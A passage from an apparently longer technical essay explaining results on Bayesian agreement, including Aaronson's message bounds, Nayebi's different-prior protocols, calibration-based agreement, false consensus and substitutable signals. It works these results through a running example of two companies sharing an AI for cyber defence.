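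A long run of reports may not reveal how to interpret them. Earlier results about hidden facts had assumed that people know how likely each signal is in each state of the world. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved that even a vanishingly small doubt about these probabilities can leave two Bayesians with very different beliefs after endless shared data.

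A variant of the example shows how. Suppose both companies now think that frequent spikes point to passwords, and both are almost sure how frequent the spikes will be. They give these probabilities to the long-run share of months with a spike:

| Share of months with a spike | First company, if passwords | First company, if software | Second company, if passwords | Second company, if software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
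| 70% | 98.6% | 0% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 98.4% |

Both again start at 50%. Each is 99% sure that the share will turn out to be 70% or 30%, and in either case they will end up certain of the same answer. But suppose the share turns out to be 50%. The first company thinks this is more likely if the group plans to use passwords than if it doesn't, by 1.4 to 0.6, so it raises its estimate to 70%. The second thinks it is less likely, by 0.4 to 1.6, so it lowers its estimate to 20%. Further reports only confirm that the share is 50%, so neither estimate changes again. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because the companies now make the same prediction about future reports, a spike in half of all months, even though they still disagree about the group.

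Each company here gave the awkward outcome a probability of only 1%, but lasting disagreement can also follow from an outcome that one party expected. Suppose the first company expects a share very close to 70% if the group plans to use passwords and very close to 30% if not, while the second expects 60% and 40%. The share turns out to be 70%, so the first company becomes practically certain that the group plans to use passwords. For the second company, that result is 10 points above what it expected with passwords and 30 points above what it expected without them.

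What the second company concludes depends on how likely it thinks large surprises are. If it thinks the chance of a miss falls with the square of its size, a 10-point miss is nine times as likely as a 30-point one. The company started at 50%, so it ends at 90%. If it had started at 20%, it would end at about 69%. The ratio stays at nine however confident the company was in its expectations. But if it thinks misses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio is about nine million, and it becomes nearly certain, like the first company. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that, in general, as doubt about the signals shrinks, agreement returns if the parties treat large surprises as extremely unlikely, but may not if they give them a higher probability. A higher probability seems sensible when a threat is too new to have a long record.

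### Recognising a difference in priors

If Hanson is right, rational parties can knowingly keep disagreeing only if each thinks its own prior had a better origin. A designer could ask the two companies for their reasons. If the first company cites its own incident records, it can share that information with the second. If it can say only that it has always seen things this way, it has given neither company a reason to trust its figure. If Critch is right, the companies may keep disagreeing without any such reason. Parties with different priors can still reach agreement, and "How much conversation it takes to agree" describes what that requires.

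But even if priors can rationally differ, a particular gap may have another cause. The parties' choices don't settle the question, because Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos proved that different priors and errors in processing information are interchangeable as far as the parties' decisions are concerned. An AI that watched the first company spend heavily on password security couldn't tell from this whether the company had an unusual prior or had misread its own logs. (The section "Why informed people keep disagreeing" covers studies that try to separate priors from information.)

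Cowen and Hanson point out that when Bayesians with different priors disagree, each party knows exactly what the other would estimate if it had the first party's information. A designer could check whether the first company can predict what the second would say after reading the first company's logs. Suppose the first company predicts 25%, but the second reads the logs and moves from 20% to 55%. The first company was then wrong about how the second thinks.

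## How much conversation it takes to agree

Even if the two companies share a prior, trust each other and reason perfectly, their estimates could still be far apart when the AI starts work if agreement takes too long. The standard protocol, in which the parties take turns announcing their estimates, always ends after finitely many steps, but those steps could take longer than either company will exist.

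Aaronson found, to his surprise, that limits on communication and computation are not major barriers to agreement between honest, rational people, though his evidence is much better for communication. He had expected these limits to explain why such people disagree. Two people who told each other everything they knew would agree, but nobody has time for that. Nor can anyone keep track of a probability for every possible state of the world, since a world described by just 10,000 yes-or-no facts has 2^10,000 possible states. He concluded that the real puzzle is where people's priors come from.

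### Why so few messages are enough

Aaronson asks for slightly less than exact agreement. Two parties *(ε, δ)-agree* if their estimates differ by at most ε, except with probability at most δ. With ε = δ = 1/4, they have at least a 75% chance of being within 25 percentage points of each other. He thinks the world would be very different if any two people could agree even this closely about future sea levels after talking for an hour.

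He proves that parties with a common prior who follow the standard protocol will (ε, δ)-agree after at most this many messages:

1 ÷ (δ × ε²)

That is 64 messages for ε = δ = 1/4 and 1,000 for ε = δ = 0.1. The formula does not depend on how much the parties know, so the result is the same whether each company holds ten incident reports or ten million.

The proof follows the *mean square* of a party's estimates. To calculate it, take the estimate that the party would give in each possible state, square it, and average the squares using the prior. A party that has seen nothing gives the same estimate in every state. A party that has seen a lot gives high estimates in some states and low ones in others, which makes the mean square larger. The proof then goes as follows:

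1. Take all the states in which the speaker would announce the same figure, say 1/3. After hearing it, the listener may give different estimates in different states of this group, but on average they equal 1/3.
2. If some numbers have an average of m, the average of their squares is m² plus their average squared distance from m. The listener's mean square therefore equals the speaker's mean square plus the mean squared gap between their estimates.
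3. If the parties don't yet (ε, δ)-agree, the gap is larger than ε with probability greater than δ, so the mean squared gap is more than δε².
4. The listener speaks next, and the same reasoning applies again. Each message that leaves the parties short of agreement therefore adds more than δε² to the mean square.
5. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the mean square can't exceed 1. It has room for at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

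Bob and Carly's conversation, in which they want to know whether a state from 1 to 9 is 3 or 4, shows the mean square growing:

| Whose estimates | States 1 to 3 | State 4 | States 5 and 6 | States 7 to 9 | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's, before anyone speaks | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/27 |
| Carly's, after Bob's first message | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 3/27 |
| Bob's, after Carly's first message | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/27 |
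| Carly's, after Bob's second message | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/27 |

The first two messages each add 1/27, which is also the mean squared gap between the two rows. The third adds nothing, because by then Bob and Carly agree in every state.

The bound is also looser than necessary. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the mean square of the estimates can't exceed their average, which is the event's prior probability q. The mean square also can't start below q², so it can grow by at most q − q², which is never more than 1/4. This reduces the 64 messages to 16 and the 1,000 to 250.

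At one message each working day, the two companies would take about a year to exchange 250 messages, but software acting for them could do it in seconds. Halving ε quadruples the bound, but the number of messages is still a weak reason for parties with a common prior to disagree when the AI has to act.

However, parties who come within ε of each other may later move apart. Aaronson notes that in some cases they would nearly agree for a long time and then disagree violently after one more message. A small gap on the day of signing therefore doesn't prove that their beliefs have settled. Still, the mean square never falls, so the limit of 1/(δε²) covers every message that leaves the parties in disagreement, including any after they had come within ε.

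### Shorter messages and larger groups

An exact estimate may have infinitely many digits, so even a few messages could require a lot of communication. Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough. He imagines a bystander, Charlie, who shares Alice and Bob's prior and hears everything they say but has no private information. Alice and Bob can both calculate Charlie's estimate at any point. Alice says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same.

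Whenever one of them says "high" or "low", Charlie's estimate moves by more than ε/4, which adds to its mean square. If both are sure to say "medium", their estimates are within ε/2 of each other. The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof is 3,072, which gives nearly 200,000 messages for ε = δ = 1/4. Aaronson did not try to reduce that constant, so the true number may be far smaller.

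In larger groups, it matters who talks to whom. Suppose N parties form a network in which each can send messages only to its neighbours. The network's *diameter*, d, is the largest number of steps that a message needs to get from one party to another. In Aaronson's protocol, estimates travel outward from one party to all the others and then back again, over and over. Every pair of parties will (ε, δ)-agree after a number of messages of this order:

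N × d² ÷ (δ × ε²)

The diameter matters because two distant parties can disagree a lot while each party between them disagrees only slightly with its neighbours. The mean square grows with the square of each gap between neighbours, so a disagreement spread over many small gaps adds much less to it than the same disagreement in one large gap.

Suppose ten companies pass messages one way round a ring. The diameter is 9, so N × d² is 810. If they send everything through an AI in the middle instead, there are 11 parties and the diameter is 2, which gives 44. These figures apply to each pair of parties separately. Making it likely that all the pairs are close at once requires dividing δ by N², which makes the bound for ten companies 100 times as large.

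### When taking turns is slow

Aaronson also constructs a case in which the standard protocol needs nearly 1/ε² messages. Alice and Bob each have a row of coins that the other can't see, and they want to estimate a quantity that starts at 1/2. It goes up by 2ε if Alice's first coin is heads and down by 2ε if it is tails. It then goes up by 2ε for each pair that matches, and down by 2ε for each pair that doesn't, along a chain: Alice's first coin and Bob's first, Bob's first and Alice's second, Alice's second and Bob's second, and so on. Knowing only one coin of a pair doesn't help, since the other is equally likely to match it or not.

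Alice's first estimate reveals her first coin. Bob compares that coin with his own first coin, and his estimate moves 2ε away from hers. Announcing his estimate reveals his first coin. Alice compares it with her second coin, and her estimate moves 2ε away from his. Each message continues to settle one disagreement and create another until they run out of coins.

A different protocol needs only two messages. Alice and Bob each report a batch of their coins in one message, but they make the later reports less and less reliable by replacing more of them with random flips. Each coin then leaves only a small gap between Alice and Bob, and the gaps are as likely to go one way as the other, so they mostly cancel out. If they instead reported a few coins accurately and then stopped, the last coin would leave them a full 2ε apart. For δ = 1/4, 17 coins each are enough, however small ε is.

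Two companies that exchange only percentages may communicate more than they need to reach agreement. It is unclear how much less communication would be enough in general. Aaronson proved only that some cases require each party to send a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε), far below 1/ε².

### Whose probability the guarantee uses

The δ in these results is the probability of failure under the parties' own prior, not the share of real conversations that will fail. If the shared prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one that both parties thought vanishingly unlikely, and the theorem allows them to disagree there for much longer. Aaronson conjectures that in some cases, parties who want to guarantee that they end up close in every state must exchange a number of bits proportional to the amount they know.

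For example, both companies might take it for granted that nobody can break a certain kind of encryption. If somebody does, the companies will be reading evidence that they never expected to see, and the figure of 1,000 messages no longer tells them anything. A shared AI may matter most on a day like that. (Even when the parties do agree, their estimate may be inaccurate, as "Whether parties who agree have pooled what they know" explains.)

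The theorem guarantees that both parties *expect* to end up close. As Aaronson points out, opponents in real arguments rarely expect to convince or be convinced. A designer could test the theorem's premises by asking each company, before they talk, how likely they are to finish within ten points of each other. If either says it is unlikely, even after a thousand messages, at least one premise doesn't hold for them.

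### The cost of working out what to say

To learn anything from Bob's "20%", Alice has to work out in which states he would have said it. That depends on what he would have inferred in each state from her earlier messages, which depends on what she would have said, and so on. Hanson called reasoners *Bayesian wannabes* if they know what a perfect Bayesian would try to calculate but lack the computing power to do it.

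Aaronson assumes that such parties can work out the value of the quantity in any fully described state, and that they can draw random samples from the states that either party would consider possible. Alice can then estimate Bob's reasoning by sampling states and imagining what he would sample in each.

Sampling causes a problem if Alice's exact estimate is very close to the boundary between two messages, because she might need an enormous number of samples to know which one to send. Aaronson solves this by having both parties add a little random noise to every message, so tiny errors no longer matter. Perfect Bayesians who add this noise still (ε, δ)-agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages. Wannabes can imitate them so closely that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knew the true state and read the whole conversation, could hardly tell the difference.

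The amount of sampling doesn't depend on how much the parties know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 1/4, that expression equals 262,144, and even 2 raised to that power has almost 79,000 digits. Aaronson admits the procedure isn't practical, but he expects that others could improve it considerably. He also says that imitating perfect Bayesians may not be the only way to reach an honest agreement. His result suggests that computation is less of an obstacle in principle, but it doesn't give two companies a method they can use.

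### Parties with different priors

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumption of a common prior. In its framework, N parties, each a person or an AI system, must agree on M tasks. Each task has D possible states and a quantity for the parties to estimate, such as how good an outcome would be. The *prior distance* between two parties is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each state. If stolen passwords and unpatched software are the only two states, the companies' prior distance is |0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8| = 1.

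The parties first exchange estimates and rule out states, much as in the standard protocol, until there is a single probability distribution from which all their current beliefs could have come. Hellman and Samet (2012) call such beliefs *consistent*. Nobody needs to have started from this distribution, and adopting it doesn't change anyone's current beliefs. But the parties can now carry on as if they had always shared a prior, so they switch to Aaronson's network protocol. The total number of messages is of this order:

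(M × N² × D) + (M³ × N⁷) ÷ (ε² × δ²)

The first term covers the search for a common prior. Each party's partition has at most D cells, so the parties can split their cells fewer than N × D times in total. In the worst network, each split may take about N messages. The second term covers the rest of the conversation, and it is larger than necessary because Nayebi squares δ. For a single task, Aaronson's network bound gives N⁵/(δε²).

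D doubles with each yes-or-no fact added to the state. If a state consists of 30 facts, such as whether each of 30 systems has had its latest security update, D is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. For two companies and one task, the first term is then about 4.3 billion messages, which would take 136 years at one message per second. With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is only 1.28 million messages, so by this bound the companies could spend almost the whole conversation dealing with their different priors.

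They could agree much faster by telling each other what they have seen. A company can specify any cell of its partition in at most 30 bits, because there are only 2³⁰ states. After at most 60 bits, each company would know everything relevant that the other had seen, and neither could learn more about the facts from further messages. Real companies hold far more than 30 relevant facts, but the number of bits needed to disclose them grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas D doubles with each additional fact.

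Nayebi's lower bounds are consistent with this shortcut. He proves that in some cases, any protocol must use at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. For ten parties, 100 tasks and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 33,000 bits, or about four kilobytes, ignoring constant factors. He concludes that encoding "all human values" in an AI is intractable, and that designers should agree on a short list of objectives. This would follow if the number of objectives were astronomically large. But the factual questions behind a joint mandate probably number in the dozens or hundreds, and for that many the bound requires little communication.

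D appears in a lower bound only for protocols in which no single bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. Nayebi considers this restriction realistic because people usually change their minds gradually, but it excludes any message that rules out a state. If the first company trusts the second and reads in the second's logs that a system has had its update, it can discard every state in which the system hasn't. This lower bound therefore doesn't apply to companies that can show each other their records.

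### What the parties must know about each other

Nayebi drops the common prior but still assumes that the parties' information partitions are common knowledge. Aaronson explains that models of this kind need the assumption because a listener must know what the speaker would have seen in each state to tell which states an announcement rules out. Without that knowledge, the message is useless to her.

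Aumann's answer is that a full description of a state includes what each party has seen. For parties with a common prior, this adds no messages under Aaronson's bound, which doesn't depend on the number of states. Nayebi's bound does depend on it, so the fuller description can add an impractical number of messages. Suppose the first company doesn't know which of 20 security reports the second has read. Including this in the description turns a 30-bit state into a 50-bit one and increases the 136 years to about 143 million.

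The companies may also disagree about which reports the other is likely to have read, which is another difference in priors. When priors differ, the second company's 20% depends on both its prior and what it has seen, so the first company must now know the second's prior as well as its partition to interpret the figure.

Even if the companies know all this, Nayebi's upper bound seems to need a further condition. Suppose they have read all of each other's files, and one still says 70% and the other 20%. Each already knows what the other will announce, so no announcement rules out any state. No single distribution can produce both figures from the same information, so the search for a common prior never ends. The proof assumes that parties who disagree will keep surprising each other until they agree, which is true of parties with a common prior but not of parties who still disagree when they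 can predict each other's announcements.

Exchanging estimates can fail to produce agreement even when the companies hold the information they need between them. Suppose each has intercepted half of a two-part signal, and the attack will come through stolen passwords if and only if the halves match. The first company thinks there is a 70% chance of a match and the second thinks there is a 20% chance, whatever their own halves look like. Since neither estimate depends on the half the company holds, neither company would learn anything about the other's half, however many times they exchanged estimates. If they showed each other the halves, both would know whether the attack will come through stolen passwords.

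Parties with different priors can therefore count on agreeing only if they disclose information that makes the difference in priors irrelevant. If they have no such information, more conversation about the facts won't help, though one party might still persuade the other that its way of estimating risks is wrong.

### Parties with limited computing power

Nayebi also extends Aaronson's noisy messages and sampling to groups of people and AI systems with different priors. His bound on the time they need is exponential in D. For the 30-bit state, the exponent would be in the billions.

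The calculation is still unmanageable when the parties share a prior. Nayebi works out an example with two parties, one task, a common prior and the undemanding target of ε = δ = 1/2. Although the parties only have to imitate perfect Bayesians roughly, the number of sampling and evaluation steps has about 19 trillion digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is an upper bound for one procedure, however, and a better procedure might need far fewer steps.

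Nayebi proves a lower bound for procedures that rely on this kind of sampling. Two priors may differ only in the probability of one rare state. If their prior distance is one in a million, the parties may need about a million samples before that state turns up. A difference this small can barely affect an estimate of an average, so it matters mainly if the rare state would be a disaster. He therefore recommends concentrating on the cases that matter most for safety instead of covering all of them evenly.

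### Calibration in place of full rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids these calculations by requiring much less of the parties. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model have different information about the same patients. Each day, they take turns forecasting the outcome of a new case until their forecasts are within ε of each other, and then the actual outcome is revealed to both.

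The parties don't have to be Bayesians. They only need *conversation calibration*, which means that a party's forecasts match how often things actually happen, even when one sorts the forecasts by what the other party said just before. For every round of the conversation and every pair of figures v and v′, it requires:

average outcome, over the cases where the party says v just after the other says v′ = v

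Suppose the two companies forecast many attacks as they come in. In 100 cases, the second company opens with 20% and the first replies with 70%. If the first company is conversation-calibrated, 70 of these attacks will involve stolen passwords. The average squared error of the 20% forecasts is then (0.7 × 0.8²) + (0.3 × 0.2²) = 0.46. For the 70% forecasts it is (0.7 × 0.3²) + (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.21. The improvement is 0.25, the square of the gap between the forecasts.

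The second company must now reply, and repeating 20% in all 100 cases would break its own calibration condition, because 70% of these attacks involve stolen passwords. It must either move towards 70% or use what it knows to separate the more likely cases from the less likely ones.

This gives the same bound as before. Each round that leaves the parties more than ε apart in more than a fraction δ of the cases reduces the average squared error by more than δε². The error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0. So in all but a fraction δ of the cases, the parties come within ε of each other after at most about 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is Aaronson's argument, with real outcomes in place of a shared prior.

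A Bayesian whose prior is correct is automatically conversation-calibrated. But the condition is far easier to meet than full rationality, since a party has to consider only its own current forecast and the last thing the other party said. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever the other party is. However, the other party has to be calibrated too, and a designer can't apply the method to a company's board.

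The method also works for larger groups. One party can act as a hub, provided it is calibrated towards each of the others and each of them is calibrated towards it. For n parties, the bound is then about 2n/(ε²δ) rounds. A shared AI that forecasts alongside its principals could be the hub.

### Exchanging preferred actions

The doctor may find it easier to name a treatment than to give a probability for every possible outcome. Collina and colleagues therefore consider a version in which the parties say only which action they think is best. They agree when each forecasts that the other's choice is within ε of the best. Agreement takes at most about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 16 for ε = δ = 1/4 and 100 for ε = δ = 0.1.

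The bound is smaller because the proof measures how useful the chosen actions turn out to be. A disagreement worth at least ε increases that usefulness in proportion to ε, while the squared error of a forecast falls only in proportion to ε². The number of rounds also doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, whereas parties who exchange forecasts of d separate quantities may need d times as many rounds as they would for one.

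But this version assumes that both parties are choosing for the same person. The doctor and the model use the same utility function, so any difference between their recommendations must come from their forecasts. The two companies want different things. If the first recommends guarding password systems, the second can't tell whether the first expects an attack there or just keeps its most valuable data there. To get round this, they could agree that each will name the action it thinks is best for the first company, and then the one it thinks is best for the second.

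### Decisions that happen only once

Conversation calibration concerns long-run frequencies, so it needs many cases. The method that Collina and colleagues propose needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, whereas the computation in Aaronson's method is exponential in that expression. For ε = δ = 1/4, the expression is about 262,000 cases, and for ε = δ = 0.1, about a billion. These figures allow for cases that arrive in the least helpful order, so cooperative parties might need far fewer.

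A company's email filter could collect a quarter of a million cases quickly. Serious attacks are much rarer, and at one a week, collecting that many would take about 5,000 years. The parties must also learn the outcome of each case, since nobody can check or correct a forecast without it.

Decisions about an AI's mandate rarely meet these conditions. Suppose the two companies must decide whether the AI may disconnect both their networks without asking anyone, and they disagree about how often it would do so by mistake. They'll make this decision once, before seeing the AI do it, and if they refuse permission they may never learn which of them was right. Their record on everyday forecasts is some evidence of good judgement, but calibration on those forecasts doesn't carry over to a different kind of question. Even if the companies count this decision as one case in a long series, the guarantee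 allows a fraction δ of cases to end in disagreement, and this could be one of them.

Collina and colleagues extend their results to a single conversation, but only between Bayesians who share a correct prior. For a one-off decision, the companies would therefore still need to share a correct prior, an assumption that calibration was meant to replace.

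## Whether parties who agree have pooled what they know

Even if the two companies share a correct prior, exchange honest estimates and arrive at the same figure, they may still be ignoring most of what they know between them. Game theorists have known since 1982 that two parties can exchange estimates until they agree exactly on a figure that both would drop if they showed each other their evidence.

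### Two coins

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Alice sees heads. Bob's coin is equally likely to match hers or not, so she says the probability of a match is 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason, so they agree and have nothing more to discuss. If they had told each other what they saw, both would know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus.

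Neither of them has made a mistake. Alice would say 1/2 however her coin had landed, so no one can learn anything about the coin from her figure. Both figures are 1/2 in all four possible states, which makes them common knowledge before anyone speaks. Aaronson's proof that conversations are short shows that the mean square of the parties' estimates rises until they agree, but not how far it rises. Here it stays at 1/4, whereas someone who saw both coins would give estimates of 0 or 1, with a mean square of 1/2.

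The two companies could be in the same position. Suppose one of two criminal groups is about to attack. The first company knows which group it is, but not how either group attacks. The second company knows which group uses stolen passwords and which exploits software flaws, but not which one is about to attack. Each company puts the chance of an attack through stolen passwords at 50%.

The companies meet Critch's assumption, since their posteriors are common knowledge and neither would revise on hearing the other's. They have no disagreement to bet on, so the AI uses Harsanyi's fixed weights and splits its effort between passwords and software. Then an engineer from the first company mentions the group's name, and the second company's estimate jumps to 0% or 100%. The companies agreed, but their beliefs would still change if either learned what the other knew. Critch's main assumption allows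 this case, though his stronger wording, in which the parties' observations are also common knowledge, would rule it out.

### When agreement does mean pooled evidence

Now suppose that each company has an alarm instead. Each alarm has an 80% chance of going off if the next attack will use stolen passwords, and a 20% chance otherwise. The alarms err independently, and the prior probability of stolen passwords is 50%. Both alarms go off, so each company privately puts the probability at 80%. When the first company announces this figure, the second learns that the other alarm went off too, and moves to 16/17, or about 94%. When the second announces its new figure, the first infers that the second's alarm also went off and moves to 94% as well, so the companies have pooled everything they know after one announcement each.

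The difference between the alarms and the coins lies in how much one party's evidence is worth to someone who already has the other's. Kong and Schoenebeck measure this in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss:

| Evidence | Value with the alarms | Value with the coins |
|---|---|---|
| One party's, on its own | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| The same party's, once the other's is known | 0.18 bits | 1 bit |
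| Both together | 0.46 bits | 1 bit |

The alarms are *substitutes*, meaning each is worth less once you have the other, while the coins are *complements*, meaning each is worth more. Kong and Schoenebeck use a simple definition of substitutes, that the parties' evidence is independent given the outcome. The alarms fit this definition, but the coins don't, because anyone who knows that they match can infer one coin from the other.

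With substitutes of this kind, the parties' combined evidence is never worth more than the sum of what each party's evidence is worth alone, and this stays true after any conversation. So if n parties talk until nobody's remaining private evidence is worth more than ε bits on its own, the unpooled evidence is worth at most n × ε bits. For two companies and ε = 0.01, that is 0.02 bits. The result holds even if the parties send only rough summaries of their estimates. It fails in the two-coin case because the evidence there is not substitutes, so one bit remains unpooled even though each party's evidence is worth nothing on its own.

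Complements also give the parties a reason to hold back. Suppose the shared AI uses a standard logarithmic scoring rule to pay each company for improving the joint forecast. Kong and Schoenebeck show that a company's expected payment equals the number of bits of information it adds. With the alarms, the first company to speak expects 0.28 bits and the second expects 0.18, so neither wants to wait. With the coins, the first company to disclose earns nothing and the second earns a full bit, so each would like the other to go first, even though this is the case in which they most need to disclose.

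### How close agreement has to be

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use a different definition of substitutes. They measure the value of evidence by how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate, and require that

value of Alice's evidence to someone who has Bob's ≤ value of Alice's evidence to someone who doesn't

The two sides of the inequality are about 0.04 and 0.09 with the alarms, and 0.25 and 0 with the coins. The inequality must also hold after any conversation has narrowed down what Alice and Bob might have seen. The remaining possibilities always form a *rectangle*, a set of possible observations for Alice combined with a set for Bob, so Frongillo and colleagues call their condition *rectangle substitutes*. The condition covers two companies that read the same threat report, since a second copy adds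 nothing to the first. The definition based on independence excludes them if the report can be wrong, because they would then share its errors.

If the condition holds, parties who nearly agree must also be close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If Alice's and Bob's estimates are nearly always close together, the cuts can be placed so that both estimates usually fall in the same interval.
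2. Bob can then usually guess which interval Alice's estimate is in, so he would learn little by being told.
3. An outsider who knew only that interval would also learn little from the rest of Alice's evidence, because the outsider already knows her estimate to within the width of the interval.
4. By the substitutes condition, the rest of her evidence is worth no more to Bob than to the outsider. So all of her evidence together would hardly change Bob's estimate.

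The guarantee is numerically weak. If a quarter of the mean squared gap between the two estimates is at most ε, then each estimate's mean squared distance from the pooled one is at most 10 × ε^(1/3). This bound is informative only when the typical gap is below about six percentage points. It guarantees that both parties are typically within ten points of the pooled estimate only when the typical gap is at most about 0.006 of a point. Real conversations may do far better than the bound guarantees, as the one about the alarms does.

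The gap here is also an average over everything the parties might have seen. Both companies happened to think 80% before they spoke, but in 32% of cases only one alarm goes off and their first figures are 80% and 20%. A designer therefore can't conclude that two principals agree in the theorem's sense just because they give the same figure on one question.

For Critch's purposes, a corollary may matter more than the theorem. Frongillo and colleagues prove that under rectangle substitutes, parties who are already close to the pooled estimate can only get closer to it on average, which rules out the sudden late disagreements Aaronson warned of. A small enough gap on the day of signing is therefore evidence that the parties' beliefs have settled. If the condition fails by a small amount δ, the bound on their distance from the pooled estimate grows by only δ.

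Squared error can understate a serious disagreement about rare disasters. If one company puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10 billion, their estimates differ by less than one percentage point. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extend the result to other measures of error, including one under which this gap is large. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), presents the same results in a chapter on when agreement implies accuracy.

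Whether principals' evidence consists of substitutes depends on why they are working together. Two banks that watch the same criminals with similar tools probably hold substitutes. But a company that knows about attackers and a company that knows about software may have joined forces because each has what the other lacks. In that case, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they have pooled what they know.

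### Competing with a simpler rule

A designer who can't tell whether the evidence consists of substitutes could ask for less than the full pooled estimate. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a sequel to *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, compares the parties' agreed forecast with the best rule in a chosen class, whose rules may use both parties' evidence. For example, the class might contain every rule that gives each warning sign a fixed number of points, whichever company spotted it, and adds up the points.

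The comparison depends on a *weak-learning condition*. If some rule that uses both parties' evidence predicts better than a constant forecast, then some rule that uses only one party's evidence must also do so, if only slightly. This must be true however the cases are distributed. Weighted sums meet the condition, because if a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's warning signs is informative, at least one person's part must be too.

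Each party must also forecast well enough that it could not improve by switching to another rule based on its own evidence, even after sorting the cases by its own forecast and the other party's last one. This is stricter than conversation calibration, which only rules out improvement by a constant correction. If both conditions hold and the parties talk for long enough, their final forecasts are about as accurate as the best rule in the joint class. For Bayesians who share a correct prior, whatever it is, the forecast they agree on is therefore at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything they have seen.

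This doesn't solve the two-coin problem. No weighted sum of the two coins predicts whether they match, so the best one is a constant 1/2, and Alice and Bob already do as well as that. The guarantee needs no assumption about the prior because it uses a lower standard. Collina and colleagues prove that their condition is strictly weaker than rectangle substitutes and that their approach requires it. Whenever the condition fails, there are cases in which neither party alone can improve on the current forecasts, but a rule using both parties' evidence would do better.

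They also show why a designer shouldn't simply collect a sealed forecast from each party and combine them. In one of their examples, the best forecast from Alice's evidence, the best from Bob's and the best from both are all weighted sums, yet no formula for combining Alice's and Bob's separate forecasts comes close to the best joint one. Conversation can recover the lost information, so even when the parties share a prior, averaging their first estimates may waste evidence that a few rounds of talk would have pooled.

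### How poor an agreed decision can be

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (August 2026) worked out how much the parties can lose by relying on agreement. The group includes Stuart Russell, Critch's co-author on the original design. The paper covers decisions in which everyone wants the same outcome and the parties take turns naming the action they think is best.

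Their worst case generalises the two coins. Alice and Bob each receive a secret number from 0 to 1,023 and must name the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 1,024. To each of them, knowing only their own number, every remainder is equally likely. The reward for a correct answer is very slightly larger when the remainder is 0, so both immediately name 0. They would never change their answer, and it would be right once in 1,024 times. If they sent their secret numbers instead, which takes ten bits each, whoever made the decision could be right every time.

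A problem's *communication complexity*, CC, is the fewest bits the parties would need to exchange to make a good decision. In problems like this one, agreement achieves only about 2^(−CC/2) of the available reward, so its value falls exponentially as CC rises. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that two parties can't do worse than this once they reach *lasting agreement*, meaning that each would name the same action whatever it had seen. The guarantee gets weaker as the evidence is divided among more parties. For a problem with a CC of 20 bits, the guaranteed share of the reward falls from about 1 in 1,000 for two parties to about 1 in 260,000 for ten.

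Lasting agreement can also take a long time to reach. In some simple problems, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of possible observations each party could have made. With a million possible observations, the parties might need roughly a million rounds, although either could state its observation in 20 bits. This is consistent with Aaronson's much shorter conversations, which bring the parties close to agreement but don't ensure that they stay close.

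Bedaywi and colleagues therefore design a conversation for the decision instead of waiting for agreement. Their algorithm sorts each party's possible observations into a few categories, chosen so that almost every short conversation would go the same way if the parties knew only the categories. Each party then reports its category. If a short and useful conversation exists, the algorithm finds one quickly, and its length doesn't depend on how many observations are possible. This assumption is weaker than the weak-learning condition in the earlier results, which Bedaywi and colleagues prove implies that such a conversation exists.

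The two companies would still have trouble using the method, because the algorithm needs a table of everything each company might have seen, with agreed probabilities, and because the companies want different outcomes. They could apply it to a factual question on which both want an accurate answer, such as how the next attack will come, and negotiate separately over whose data to protect.

### AI agents that exchange actions or probabilities

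Each company may leave these conversations to its own AI agent. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026), Shi, Hussing and colleagues compared agents that tell each other only which action they prefer with agents that state a probability for each action.

They begin with a model in which the difference is easy to calculate. Alice sees the first and third of three coins, and Bob sees the second. The probability that "yes" is the right action starts at 50% and changes in three steps:

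- up 20 points if the first coin is heads, and down 20 if it is tails
- up 15 points if the first two coins match, and down 15 if they don't
- up 10 points if the number of tails among all three is even, and down 10 if it is odd.

Suppose the coins are heads, tails, heads. If the agents exchange probabilities, Alice first says 70%, which reveals that her first coin is heads. Bob knows that the second coin doesn't match it, and says 55%. Alice can now tell that there is exactly one tail, and says 45%. The right choice is "no".

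If they exchange only actions, Alice first says "yes". Bob's estimate is 55%, so he also says "yes". He would have said the same if his coin had been heads, so Alice learns nothing and repeats "yes". They agree from the start and choose the wrong action. This happens whenever the second coin is tails and the third is heads, which is a quarter of the time.

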